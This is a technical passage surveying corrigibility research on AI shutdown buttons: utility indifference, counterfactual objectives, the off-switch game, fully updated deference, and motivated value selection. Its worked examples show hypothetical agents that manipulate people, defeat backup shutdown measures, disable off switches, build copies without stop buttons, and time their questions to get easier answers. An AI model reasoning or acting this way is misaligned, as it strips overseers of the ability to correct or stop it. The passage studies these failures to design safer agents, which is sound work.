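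Conditioning on Ana wanting coffee, unlike setting her want by intervention, means keeping only the possible histories in which she wants it, and these may be unusual in other ways. If she tends to go off tea after a bad night's sleep, learning that she wants coffee makes it more likely that she slept badly, but setting her want by intervention doesn't change that probability.

This difference prevents the coin trick that broke the first indifference method. Under do(no press), the coin's chance of landing tails is unchanged, so the agent gains nothing by building an arm that presses its button after tails. Arbital's entry on corrigibility warns that an agent that treats the probability of a press as fixed will use the button as an "outcome pump". Intervention removes this danger, which arises if the agent calculates its two cases by conditioning.

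### One score for each setting

The objective comes from two AI researchers, Jessica Taylor and Chris Olah. For a button that switches the agent from a first goal U₁ to a second goal U₂, a policy π scores

w × E[ U₂ | do(press); π ] + (1 − w) × E[ U₁ | do(no press); π ],

where w is a fixed weight between 0 and 1.

In *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (2016), Taylor describes a physical device that would have the same effect. A hidden three-sided die determines how the button behaves. With a tiny probability ε, the button jams and nobody can push it down. With the same probability, it goes down by itself. Otherwise it works normally. The agent can see the button but not the die, and it earns utility only in the two rare cases: (1 − w) × U₁ if the button jams, and w × U₂ if it goes down by itself. Pushing or guarding the button makes no difference in either case,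 so the agent has no reason to do either.

If w is close to 0, the agent prepares almost entirely for its first goal, much as it does under the indifference method. With an intermediate w, it works for both goals until it sees the button's state, then follows whichever goal applies. Taylor expects it to gather resources beforehand and to put off important decisions until it knows which goal to follow.

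Suppose a robot has to fill a cauldron, and its stop button won't work until someone repairs a circuit breaker. A robot that is sure nobody will press the button has no reason to make the repair. One that gives a weight of 0.5 each to the button being pressed and not being pressed will spend a little time on the repair, because in half of its calculation it needs to know that it should stop. But it has no preference about whether the button is pressed, so it may step on the button if it's in the way on the floor.

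In Ana's case, her want takes the place of the button. With a weight of 0.5 on coffee, the main plans score as follows:

| Plan | Cup if her want is set to coffee | Cup if her want is set to tea | Costs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone, buy nothing | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Leave her alone, buy coffee, serve what she wants | 10 | 6 | 1 | **7** |
| Persuade her to want coffee, buy it | 10 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
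| Persuade her to stay with tea, buy nothing | 0 | 6 | 1 | 2 |

The agent buys the coffee and leaves her alone. No weight would make persuasion worthwhile, since it lowers the reward by 1 and can't raise either cup score.

The agent also protects its means of learning what Ana wants. If she sends her request by phone and the phone breaks, the best the agent can do is buy coffee and always serve it, which scores 4. It would accept a loss of up to 3 in its score to keep the phone working, while the agent with full compensation wouldn't accept a loss of 0.1.

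### Bad bets

The agent buys coffee whenever its weight w on coffee is above 0.1, because 10w then exceeds the price of 1. It does so even if the true chance that Ana will switch is 1%. At that chance, the coffee is worth only 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 to her on average, but an agent with a weight of 0.5 would pay up to 5 for it.

Choosing a better weight is hard because the right weight also depends on the scale of the two goals. Doubling the value of coffee has the same effect on the agent's choices as doubling coffee's weight relative to tea's.

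Taylor calls such choices bad bets. They arise because the agent cares only about cases in which the state of the button is unrelated to what people intend. Suppose the agent sees a finger on the button, so a press is now 99% likely, and someone offers it a coupon that pays a dollar if the button stays up. The coupon is worth 1 cent, but an agent that gives its two goals equal weight, and whose goals value money equally, will pay up to 50 cents for it. The agent does not treat the finger as evidence about which case it is in. Anyone with ordinary beliefs could make money by selling it such coupons.

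Whether the agent accepts a bet can depend on its wording. Suppose people are certain to press the button, and someone offers the agent 2 units of its first goal if nobody presses, in exchange for 1 unit now. If the intervention do(no press) changes only what the button registers, the agent still expects people to press it, so it expects to lose 1 unit and refuses. But if the deal pays out when the button registers no press, the agent expects to gain 1 unit and accepts. It then loses 1 unit, because the button will register a press. A designer could try to make the agent assume that nobody can base a payment on what the button registers, but that assumption is false and would be hard to build in.

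### Defending against backstops

Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out a second problem to Taylor. If people press the button and nothing happens, they will try to stop the agent some other way, perhaps with bombs. This objective gives the agent a reason to defeat such backstops.

Part of the agent's score comes from the case in which the button is jammed and stays up when pushed. People who want a shutdown will then push it, see that it failed, and turn to the bombs. That would be bad for U₁, so the agent gains by preventing it beforehand, for example by manipulating them. The agent has this motive even if the button works, because it gives the jammed case the same weight either way.

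Taylor considers asking people not to use bombs if the button fails, but finds this brittle and unrealistic. It would also remove the protection people would need most if the button did fail. She traces both problems to the agent ignoring nearly all of the real probability, which gives it strange beliefs about how button presses relate to people's intentions. She thinks a solution that avoids causal counterfactuals would be better, but isn't sure one exists.

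### Using the real odds

Repairing this by using the actual probability of a press as the weight would let the agent raise its score by changing that probability. In *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016), Taylor formalised an idea of Olah's that avoids this. The method holds the probability of a press at the value a given policy produces, and counts that policy as optimal if no other policy would score higher with the probability held there. At least one such policy always exists if policies can include random choices.

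The result can be strange. In her first example, the agent has four possible actions. If it makes ten paperclips, people will press the button.

| Action | Value if the button stays up | Value if the button goes down |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | 0 | 5 |
| Make ten paperclips | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button and make nine paperclips | 9 | 0 |

No single action is stable. If the agent plans to shut down, nobody will press the button, so it would do better to make paperclips. If it plans to make ten paperclips, people will press the button, so it would do better to shut down. The only stable policy is to choose each action with probability one half, and the agent calculates that each is worth 5. In fact, the agent always gets 0, because it shuts down when nobody has pressed the button and makes paperclips when people are about to press it.

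The outcome is better in Ana's problem. If the agent leaves her alone, she switches with probability 0.3, and with that probability as the weight, no plan scores higher than buying the coffee and serving what she asks for, which scores 6.2. Persuading her to want coffee isn't a stable plan, because with the probability held at 1, the agent would score higher by not persuading her. If the true chance of a switch were 1%, the stable plan would be to buy nothing, so the agent would avoid the bad bet.

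The agent still ignores evidence that arrives later. The weight belongs to the policy as a whole, so it stays at 0.3 even if the agent hears Ana tell a friend that she no longer likes tea, which makes a switch 99% likely. The agent would pay at most 3 for the coffee, although it is now worth 9.9. It would also overpay for the coupon, even with a finger on the button.

A proposal from October 2018 lets the agent learn from such evidence. It intervenes on a larger variable F, which includes people's behaviour as well as the state of the button. The agent maximises

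Σ_f P(F = f | π₀) × E[ U_f | do(F = f); π ],

where U_f is the goal that applies when F has the value f, and π₀ is a fixed reference policy, such as doing nothing. Because π₀ is fixed, the agent can't change the probabilities. But a finger on the button now goes together with a press. When the agent sees the finger, the case with a press gets 99 times the weight of the case without one, and the coupon is worth about a cent. The motive to defeat backstops shrinks too, since a jammed button under a pressing finger gets very little weight. A very strong maximiser might still defend itself if doing so cost almost nothing, but a weaker one probably wouldn't bother.

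The price is overconfidence. If the agent's observations convince it that nobody will press the button, it stops preparing for a press, and it may resist one. People need a shutdown button most when the agent is malfunctioning, and a malfunctioning agent may well be wrong about the button. The 2018 proposal treats this as a fatal objection to pure learning and replaces it with a mixture:

(1 − ε) × (the score with learned weights) + ε × (the score with fixed weights).

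If the fixed weights are equal, the case with a press always gets at least ε/2 of the total, whatever the agent believes. This minimum keeps a faulty model from reducing the weight to zero, but it will sometimes be higher than the evidence warrants. When the agent rightly expects no press, it will overprepare for one and pay slightly too much for coupons that pay out after a press.

This matters more for some tasks than others. Shutting down usually takes few resources, so an agent that slightly overestimates the chance of a shutdown loses little, and a minimum weight is worth having. When preparing for the second goal takes many resources, as with manufacturing tables, learned weights waste less. The distinction is less clear in a dangerous environment, where the agent might need many resources to keep even a simple shutdown button working.

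Another idea is to score each policy under several sets of weights and count only its lowest score. The agent can still make bad bets under this rule. Suppose one set uses Ana's true chance of switching, 1%, and another uses 50%. Buying nothing scores 5.94 under the first and 3 under the second, so its lowest score is 3. Buying coffee raises the lowest score if it costs less than about 3, even though the coffee is worth only 0.1 to her on average.

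### Setting what people want

In Taylor's version, the intervention sets the button but leaves people's intentions alone. That is why the agent imagines people pressing a jammed button and then turning to bombs. A contributor who writes as tailcalled moved the intervention from the button to the intentions in *Stop button* (2021). The proposed utility function is

U = B_s + V_f.

B measures whether the button goes down and the agent shuts down soon afterwards, and V is whatever goal the agent started with. The subscript s marks an intervention that makes a human try to press the button, and f marks one that keeps everyone from trying. The agent therefore does best if it would stop whenever people wanted it to and would otherwise pursue V.

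This gives the agent no reason to influence whether people want to press the button, because the interventions fix that. Blocking the button would lower B_s and pressing it unasked would lower V_f, so the agent gains nothing by doing either. If people become so fond of the agent that they plan to destroy the button, the agent has a reason to dissuade them. The backstop problem also disappears if the variable covers the wish to stop the agent by any means, because in the f case nobody tries to use a bomb.

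tailcalled lists several unwanted effects. Someone who wants to press the button might trip on the way, so the agent has a reason to watch people closely for signs of the wish and to press the button for them. It also has a reason to keep them alive so that they can still want it to stop, which isn't the same as keeping them well. The threat of a shutdown doesn't motivate it to please anyone, so any concern for people has to be part of V. And somebody has to decide who counts, since on the original wording a single person anywhere could stop the agent.

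The most serious gap is that the agent has no reason to connect the machines it builds to its stop button. tailcalled describes an outcome in which the agent shuts down when asked but its drones carry on and kill everyone, and both terms of the utility function are still high. Nate Soares, first author on the 2015 corrigibility paper, added in the comments that the agent benefits from building such machines, because it can create a copy without a stop button, press its own, and do well in both cases. tailcalled left this to a separate measure that would penalise the agent for large effects on the world.

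### When wants have ordinary causes

Soares mainly asked how the agent would treat a wish that nobody had set by intervention. People usually want to stop a machine because of something it has done. In his example, an agent sees its prospects under V worsen on Monday and considers frightening people into pressing the button. It decides not to, because wishes it causes don't count. On Tuesday, its plans for V involve killing everyone, and people who see the preparations want to shut it down. These wishes also have ordinary causes, so by the same reasoning the agent ignores them and locks the doors. Soares couldn't see how an agent could treat people's wishes as evidence about what to do without also having a reason to cause them.

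In reply, tailcalled described how the agent would learn. A trainer would run it in a simulated world and override what the simulated people want, in either direction. Sometimes the override would make them want a shutdown just after the agent had built a lair it could lock. The agent couldn't tell this wish from one that arose normally, so training would discourage it from locking the lair in either case. If people already wanted to press the button, an override that made them want to would change nothing.

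Soares replied that an agent in this world would gain by frightening people as a test. If they still didn't reach for the button, it would know that an override was stopping them and that it could pursue V undisturbed. tailcalled admitted that the post had described the training wrongly. The overrides have to apply from the beginning, and people's wishes must never depend on anything the agent does. Even then, Soares found versions in which the agent could learn which goal applied by frightening people and observing their first reaction.

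He eventually proposed a version that he couldn't break in half a minute. In this version, the agent is certain that a random process, independent of its own behaviour, determines how strongly people want a shutdown at each time. If their desire ever crosses a threshold, the agent gets its utility from shutting down; otherwise, it gets its utility from V. The agent would watch people closely but see no benefit in manipulating them or hiding its purposes. tailcalled pointed out that if the process runs forever, the desire will almost certainly cross the threshold at some point, so the agent might as well shut down at once. Soares thought the proposal had the core of a good idea, but it didn't make him much more hopeful of a satisfying solution.

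He still doubted that training could produce or preserve this belief. In training, people's wishes never depend on what the agent does, but in the real world they do. A capable agent would notice the difference, and its designers could then learn little from its good behaviour in training. tailcalled expected a neural network to learn an exception for this one kind of human behaviour. An agent that shut down as soon as people objected would also have little time to notice anything unusual. The second point is reasonable for a stop button, although tailcalled admitted to having underestimated the objection. Soares distrusts any method that works only if the agent doesn't find out what is going on.

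Even if the belief lasts, others can exploit it. Soares noted that anyone can win money from the agent by betting that people will want to shut it down as soon as it starts acting frighteningly. tailcalled noted that such a bet could itself be dangerous, because someone could offer the agent $100,000 to do something very unsafe, payable only if nobody shuts it down. The agent would accept because it would think the unsafe act made a shutdown no more likely.

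### From one button to many wants

An assistant has to follow many wants over a long time, so it can't rely on shutting down before it notices that people react to it. tailcalled later accepted this as a strong objection to using the method beyond the stop button, and illustrated it with an agent that plans the food for a meetup.

In each round of training, the trainer secretly picks a food, such as pizza or a vegetable stir-fry. An override makes the simulated people talk about wanting that food, at random times and for random reasons, and the agent earns a reward if they get it. The agent learns to listen, because what people say is its only evidence about the secret choice. It has no reason to change what they say.

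At a real meetup, people raise the ethics of meat just after the agent has suggested beef, rather than at random. One such objection could be a coincidence, but several are better explained as reactions to the agent's suggestions. By the logic of its training, the agent should then stop treating the objections as evidence about the secret choice, and it has no other reason to respect them.

More training of the same kind doesn't help much. Random overrides will sometimes look like reactions, but a run of such coincidences becomes exponentially less likely as it gets longer. An agent that starts to disregard people after a few of these coincidences therefore loses almost no reward in training. A stop button avoids most of this problem because it carries only one piece of information, and the agent stops once it receives it. The more people need to tell the agent, and the longer they keep telling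 it, the more evidence it has that it is no longer in training.

tailcalled's next attempt combined the two operations that Taylor and Olah had kept apart. Let S be the condition that people do come to want a shutdown, for whatever ordinary reasons, and F the condition that they don't. Within each condition C, the agent's score is

Control(C) = E[ B_s | C ] + E[ V_f | C ],

and its utility is Control(S) + Control(F). Conditioning keeps the imagined situations close to real ones, so the interventions can be smaller. But it also brings back some of the trouble with news. Suppose the agent seizes its button and starts mass-producing paperclips in public. To calculate Control(F), it has to imagine that people see this and still don't want to stop it. The best explanation tailcalled could think of was something like a black hole swallowing the Earth. The agent would avoid the seizure because it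 would make that sort of catastrophe part of the calculation. This happens to be the right behaviour, but tailcalled didn't consider the reasoning sane and wanted a principled repair.

### The two-day verdicts

The table compares ways of setting the weight on coffee, with coffee at its usual price of 1. The figures in brackets are again the expected value to Ana.

| Weight on coffee | If she switches with probability 0.3 | If she switches with probability 0.01 |
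|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | Buys coffee (6.2) | Buys coffee (5.04) |
| Her chance of switching if left alone | Buys coffee (6.2) | Buys nothing (5.94) |
| Mixture with ε = 0.1 | Buys coffee (6.2) | Buys nothing (5.94) |
| Mixture with ε = 0.2 | Buys coffee (6.2) | Buys coffee (5.04) |
| Lowest score under 0.5 and her true chance | Buys coffee (6.2) | Buys coffee (5.04) |

None of these agents persuades her. The mixture with ε = 0.1 avoids the bad bet because it puts a weight of only 0.059 on coffee when her true chance of switching is 1%. But it doesn't protect her if the agent is wrongly certain that she will stay with tea. The minimum weight of 0.05 then makes coffee worth 0.5 to the agent, which is less than the price. The agent would buy coffee only if ε were above 0.2, and then it would also buy coffee when she really was certain to want tea.

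These results depend on intervening on Ana's want itself. Suppose the designer can identify only the message she sends on day 2, and intervenes on that instead. The agent serves whatever the message requests, and Ana pours away any cup she doesn't want. Under do(message = coffee), she still wants coffee with probability only 0.3, and under do(message = tea), she wants tea with probability 0.7. With equal weights, buying coffee and leaving her alone scores

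0.5 × 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 6 − 1 = 2.6.

Persuading Ana to want coffee and buying it scores 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3, so the agent persuades her. The designer must therefore find the variable in the agent's model that represents what Ana wants, although the agent can observe only what she says and does.

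## Deferring because the person knows what she wants

Compensation and counterfactual scores take away the agent's stake in what Ana decides. An assistance game gives the agent a reason to leave the decision to her, because she knows what she wants and it doesn't. The game has two players, a person and an agent, who share one utility function that only the person knows. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) lists three principles behind the game: the agent's only objective is to satisfy the person's preferences, it starts out uncertain about what they are, and her behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. Researchers also call the game cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, after inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out what someone values from what she does.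 The game turns the *de dicto* reading of "do what she wants" into a formal problem, although in the standard version her preferences never change.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the idea to one decision. The agent is considering an action whose value to the person, U, it doesn't know. It has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass her off switch, which is worth U.
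- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can tell her its plan and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the agent thinks U is 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. If the person knows U and allows the action only when U is positive, waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The agent gains 4 by waiting, which is the expected harm the person would prevent.

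In general, the gain from waiting for a person who always chooses correctly is

E[ max(U, 0) ] − max( E[U], 0 ).

The first term is the expected value of choosing the better option after U is known, and the second is the expected value of choosing beforehand. The difference can't be negative, because free information can't hurt someone who uses it well. It is positive whenever the agent thinks U could be either above or below zero. If an agent thinks its action has a 99% chance of being worth 10 and a 1% chance of being worth −10, it still gains 0.1 on average by waiting.

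The argument holds only if her choice depends on U. If lightning switched the agent off half the time, waiting would be worth only 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the agent would do better to act at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent that treats a person like lightning is at best indifferent to her switch, much like the agents that Soares and colleagues studied.

### When the person makes mistakes

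If the person chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e in the example, and the agent should wait only if e is below 0.4. An agent that is 95% sure of its action should wait only if e is below 0.05. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, the agent defers if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. This can be the right rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and think it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch.

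They also work out a smoother case. The agent's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The person lets the agent go ahead with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

so she seldom errs when much is at stake. If β is close to 0 she hardly errs at all, and if it is very large she chooses almost at random. The gain from waiting is then

σ² × E[ π′(U) ] − |μ| × P(she overrules the agent's best guess),

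where π′(U) is how steeply her chance of agreeing rises with U. The second term is what the agent would lose if she overruled it at random. The first is what it gains because her choice depends on U, and it grows with the agent's uncertainty.

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. If a designer made it more uncertain than that, it was more willing to wait for the person's decision but worse at choosing what to propose. The loss was larger when the agent had more actions to choose from.

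Later work made the game more precise. Wängberg and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, treated it as a game of incomplete information, where chance determines what kind of person the agent faces. Benavoli and colleagues object that the irrational person in that version picks whatever is worst for her. In their version, the agent learns from a record of her choices, some of them mistaken. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices each, an agent that kept only its single best estimate of her utility never deferred. They also proved that if asking carries any penalty, an agent with no uncertainty never defers, even to someone who makes no mistakes.

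Some apparent mistakes come from the way the agent asks. A person may judge options by two standards, such as taste and health, and have no settled way to trade one off against the other. If the agent makes her choose, she may weigh the standards differently each time and contradict herself. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a fully rational person will then look error-prone, and an agent that is sure of her utilities will stop deferring to her. They propose letting her say that she can't rank the options. They think the usual training of language models has this fault from the start, because it relies on forced choices between two answers.

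### When the agent's model of her is wrong

An agent's doubts protect the person only if they cover what it has got wrong. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows this with a small game. The agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The person knows which and advises the agent. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error makes the agent believe the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. A faulty agent takes the risky action whatever she says, because it expects more than 1 in either case. This yields −50 in 5% of games, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. The other games yield at most 2 each, so her expected result is negative however she plays.

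Carey then adds a shutdown order and tries several ways of getting a faulty agent to follow it.

| Design | What the faulty agent does | Can she expect a positive result? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decides whether to obey | Ignores the order | No |
| Its code forces it to obey | Shuts down | Yes, 0.9 |
| Forced to obey, but it can avoid the place where the order works | Avoids that place | No |
| The same, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as does a sound agent | No, 0 |
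| The same, with compensation for shutdown, if avoidance costs a little | Shuts down | Yes |
| The same, with compensation for shutdown, if avoidance pays a little | Avoids that place | No |

These results are consistent with the off-switch theorem, which assumes that the agent's beliefs about the person's utility are correct given its evidence. But Carey points out that a mistaken reward function is one of the failures that people need a shutdown button for. A reliable agent would have to be uncertain about everything that might matter, and it couldn't feasibly reason exactly over all those possibilities. Milli and colleagues had suggested that an agent should follow orders for a while and check whether its model predicts them. Carey replies that checking for some errors still leaves people unable to correct the agent when it makes others.

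The usual models of how people choose are also wrong, though in subtler ways than a sign error. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, name three common ones. One assumes that people choose perfectly, and the other two assume that they choose with particular kinds of randomness. Real behaviour is much more complicated, so Skalse and Abate work out how far it can depart from each model before the agent draws false conclusions. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that treating an irrational person as merely noisy can be worse than keeping the initial guess about what she wants. But when the agent had the right model of her irrationality, it learned more from her than from a rational person, because her behaviour varied more with what she wanted.

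### An agent with nothing left to learn

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the off switch is the agent's only source of information about U. With other sources, the agent might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference, centres on this.

In the earlier example, suppose the agent can disable the switch and find out U in some other way, reducing the total value by k. This is worth 6 − k, while waiting for a person who errs with probability e is worth 6 − 10e. The agent defers only if 10e is less than k. If she errs 1% of the time, it will take control whenever k is less than 0.1.

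If the agent does find out U, the person loses little by this. The danger comes from a faulty rule for learning what she wants. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post that explains the dispute, describes an agent whose rule leads it to value paperclips in people's favourite colour. When people try to switch it off, they argue that if they stay in charge they will at least get the colour right, which the agent cares about. The agent asks for their favourite colour, learns that it is red, and has no further reason to keep them in charge. As the post explains, more evidence brings the agent closer to what it would believe people want if it had all the evidence, but nothing guarantees that this belief matches what they actually want.

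According to the post, Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, rejected the claim that nobody knows how to build such agents, saying it is true at most of agents based purely on deep learning. He also denied that a rule for learning human values merely moves the problem up a level. He argued that someone who can't write down the square root of a trillion-digit number still makes real progress by writing a correct algorithm for finding it. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct learning rule would be much simpler than a full description of human preferences, but answered that being about learning doesn't make a wrong rule any easier to correct.

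Russell's third reply was that the agent would let people switch it off, for the reasons in the original paper. He stressed that the agent starts with weak beliefs and converges only gradually. This is a good answer while the agent can still learn something from the person's decision that it can't learn more easily elsewhere. After that, the off-switch game gives the agent no reason to defer, nor does it give one earlier if the agent can keep control while it learns.

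Benavoli and colleagues give the agent a reason to defer besides its own ignorance. They first consider a bonus for following the person's current instruction about shutdown. The bonus must exceed anything the agent could gain on its tasks by disobeying, so it must be infinite if the number of tasks is unlimited. But an infinite bonus would leave the agent unable to compare two obedient plans. They therefore have the agent rank plans by obedience first and use the tasks only to break ties. This ranking is called non-Archimedean because no number of completed tasks can add up to one act of obedience. It makes deference a separate, top-ranked goal, so the agent obeys even when it thinks it knows better.

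### Obedience if her values were different

Carey returned to the problem with Tom Everitt. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define what an agent must do for a person to control its shutdown, without assuming that it is uncertain or that it maximises anything. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

1. It is obedient: if something made the person ask for shutdown, the agent and anything it had built would certainly shut down.
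2. It ensures that she is vigilant. She asks for shutdown whenever, on the information she has, she would expect to be worse off if the agent continued.
3. It is cautious: shutting it down would not leave her below a neutral level of utility, which they set at 0.

The third condition stops the agent from making itself indispensable. Together the three conditions guarantee that the person doesn't lose on average. Whenever she expects to do worse with the agent running, she asks it to stop and it does. Otherwise, she expects to do at least as well as with it off. So her expected total is at least what shutdown would give her, which is at least 0.

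An agent can also shut down at the right times without being told. Carey and Everitt call this shutdown alignment and contrast it with obedience using two versions of a chatbot. The first obeys the user without manipulating her. The second manipulates her into giving the wrong instruction and then does the opposite, so it stops exactly when she would want it to. Both serve her as long as the second version's theory of her values is right. But if she comes to care only about being obeyed, the second version scores −1 by her new values, worse than the 0 she would get if it were off.

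Alex Turner had proposed a general test of this kind, called non-obstruction. An agent passes if the person would do at least as well as if it shut down, even if she had different values and acted on them. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent passes for every change in her values that leaves her vigilant if and only if the agent is obedient and ensures vigilance. Obedience therefore has an advantage over good guesses about what she wants, because it still works when the guesses are wrong.

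The result is hard to apply because a designer can't check whether someone is vigilant without knowing her utility function, and with that function an agent could simply maximise it. Carey and Everitt suggest substitutes, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of her or favouring actions with small or reversible effects, but these don't provide the certainty the theorem requires. They also show that strong conditions are needed to guarantee that an assistance-game agent shuts down when it should. For example, it must know her values and everything she has observed.

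Carey and Everitt's theorem covers how the agent would fare if the person had valued something else. It doesn't cover her values changing over time, and it doesn't rule out the agent causing such a change. They admit that an instructable agent could alter her preferences about other things, provided she remained better off with it than without it. For example, it might cure cancer while manipulating her into giving it more computing power.

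### Asking again when wants change

If Ana's wants can change, the agent no longer runs out of things to learn. In the two-day example, suppose the agent has bought coffee and can learn what Ana wants on day 2 only by asking her. Let p be the probability that she wants coffee. Without asking, the agent serves whichever drink has the higher expected value, which is 6(1 − p) for tea and 10p for coffee. If it asks, it always serves the right drink, so its expected value is the sum of the two. Asking is therefore worth the smaller of 6(1 − p) and 10p, which is 3 when p is 0.3 and 0.1 when p is 0.01.

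Now let the days go on, with both drinks always in the house. Each day there is a 0.05 chance that Ana's want flips, from tea to coffee or back. The chance that it differs from her last answer after n days is

(1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 2,

which is 0.05 after one day, 0.095 after two and about 0.136 after three. If she last said tea, asking is worth 0.5, 0.95 and 1.36 on those days. An agent that counts only that day's cup, and for which asking costs 1, asks again on the third day. If she last said coffee, it waits until the fourth, because serving the wrong drink then loses 6 instead of 10. An agent that also counts the use of the answer on later days would ask a day sooner in each case.

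This partly answers the objection about fully updated agents, since what the agent learned about Ana goes out of date. But the agent has a reason to ask only while it can't predict how her desires will change. Once it learns that she always drinks tea at weekends and coffee on working days, it never needs to ask again. It can also stop asking before it is certain. If asking carries a penalty of 1 and the agent expects her to want tea, it stops asking once it is at least 90% sure.

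An agent can also ask Ana what she wants without deferring to her. Even after disabling its off switch, it can question her every third day and serve her the right drink. Her changing desires give it a reason to keep listening to her, but no reason to let her keep the power to stop it, unless that is the easiest way to find out what she wants.

A change in what a person wants can even make an agent less likely to defer to her, if the agent mistakes the change for an error. Suppose that Ana says which drink she wants once a day and names the wrong one 10% of the time. She says tea for ten days and then coffee for three. An agent that began with even odds and assumes that her want is fixed now puts the odds at almost five million to one that she still wants tea. It should overrule her by the rule in the off-switch game, since it estimates that she is far more likely to be wrong than it is.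 An agent that hears the same answers but allows for a 5% chance of a flip each day is about 97% sure that she wants coffee. Ana may also be unable to rank tea and coffee, in which case both agents are wrong to infer a preference.

### Choosing whom and when to ask

An agent that learns by asking can influence what it learns. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, studies this with a problem called "cake or death". An agent considers two utility functions equally likely to be correct, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which is right.

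The agent should ask. Half the time it will learn that cake is right and score 1, and half the time it will learn that death is right and score 3, for an average of 2. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths and scores an average of 1.5, since death is right only half the time. But an agent that judges its later actions by its present, evenly split values prefers not to ask. By those values, one cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5, so asking averages only 1. Armstrong calls this the naive version of the problem.

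Scoring later actions by later values removes that mistake but leaves a subtler one. Suppose the agent already knows that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will have to bake one cake, for a score of 1. If it doesn't, its values stay evenly split between cakes and deaths, and it scores 1.5 by causing three deaths, so it avoids asking. If cakes were the easier option, it would go to great lengths to ask, even though it already knows the answer.

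Armstrong's remedy is a condition that he calls conservation of expected ethics. Let C(u) mean that u is the correct utility function. For every u and every action a, the agent must have

E[ P(C(u)) after a ] = P(C(u)) now.

The agent may expect to learn which function is correct, but it can't expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction. If it knows it will be told "cake", it must already believe that the person wants cake, so it gains nothing by staying silent.

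Even this isn't enough, because some answers mix values with facts. Suppose the agent can make either three of one thing or one of the other, and will find out which is easier before it acts. It expects to score 1.5. If someone reliable is about to tell it that the right thing is whichever is harder to make, it expects to score only 1 after listening, so it would rather not listen. The condition still holds, because the agent's probability that cake is the right thing stays at one half throughout. Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold given any fact h, such as the fact that cakes are hard to make.

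An extended version of the problem gives the agent much more control over the answer. The agent can ask one person, chosen from 100 Harrys, who all say "cake", and one Gertrude, who says "death". Before it asks, it will create 1,000 new people and can decide how many are Harrys and how many are Gertrudes. It can also refuse to ask, or remove its own ability to learn. With the scores used above, asking a Harry is worth 1 and asking a Gertrude is worth 3, so the agent asks a Gertrude. Requiring it to ask someone at random doesn't stop it from influencing the answer, because it can make all 1,000 new people Gertrudes. A random person then says "death" about 91% of the time, and asking is worth about 2.8.

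Nobody in this story lies, and the agent doesn't change anyone's mind. Armstrong lists less fanciful methods, such as asking when people are tired, using ambiguous words or leading questions, and choosing hypothetical cases known to bring out one reaction. His condition removes the motive for all of them. The agent knows beforehand what Harry and Gertrude will say, so hearing it can't change what the agent believes to be right. The agent must therefore already have a view about whose answers count, which the condition doesn't supply. Armstrong isn't sure how to build an agent that satisfies the condition, or whether the condition is too strict to be useful, and he turns to the indifference method as a rougher alternative.

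An agent faces the same choice with one person whose wants change. Suppose Ana reliably wants tea in the morning and coffee in the afternoon, and the agent has both but may serve her only one cup. It does best to offer the cup in the afternoon, when her answer is worth 10 instead of 6. That is harmless with drinks, but an agent that is free to choose the time could also ask about her savings late at night, when she is easier to satisfy. Her answers would still be true when she gave them. A fixed timetable for questions would move the choice of time from the agent to whoever wrote the timetable.

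### The two-day verdicts

In the table, the agent must ask Ana to learn what she wants on day 2, unless it has already made sure of the answer by persuading her. Asking carries no penalty except where the table lists one.

| Agent | What it does | Value to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Judges by her wants of the moment | Persuades her to want coffee and serves it | 8 |
| The same, but unable to persuade her | Buys coffee, asks, serves what she wants | 6.2 |
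| The same, if asking costs 1 | Buys coffee, asks, serves what she wants | 5.2 |
| The same, if asking costs 3 | Buys nothing, serves tea | 4.2 |
| Meets Armstrong's condition, with the want she would have had as the correct one | Buys coffee, asks, serves what she wants | 6.2 |

Uncertainty about what Ana wants makes the agent ask her, but it doesn't remove the incentive to influence her and can strengthen it, because an agent that has already shaped what she will want doesn't have to ask. If the agent could persuade her only to stay with tea, that plan would be worth 5, while the intended plan is worth 6.2 minus the value lost by asking. The agent would therefore persuade her whenever asking would lose more than 1.2 in value.

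Armstrong's condition blocks this if the designer defines the correct want as the one Ana would have had without the agent. Persuading her can't change that want and would make her answer useless as evidence of it, so the agent asks her without trying to influence her answer. If the designer defines the correct want as whatever she says on day 2, persuading her changes which want is correct, which violates the condition.

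## When the agent has preferred states of its own

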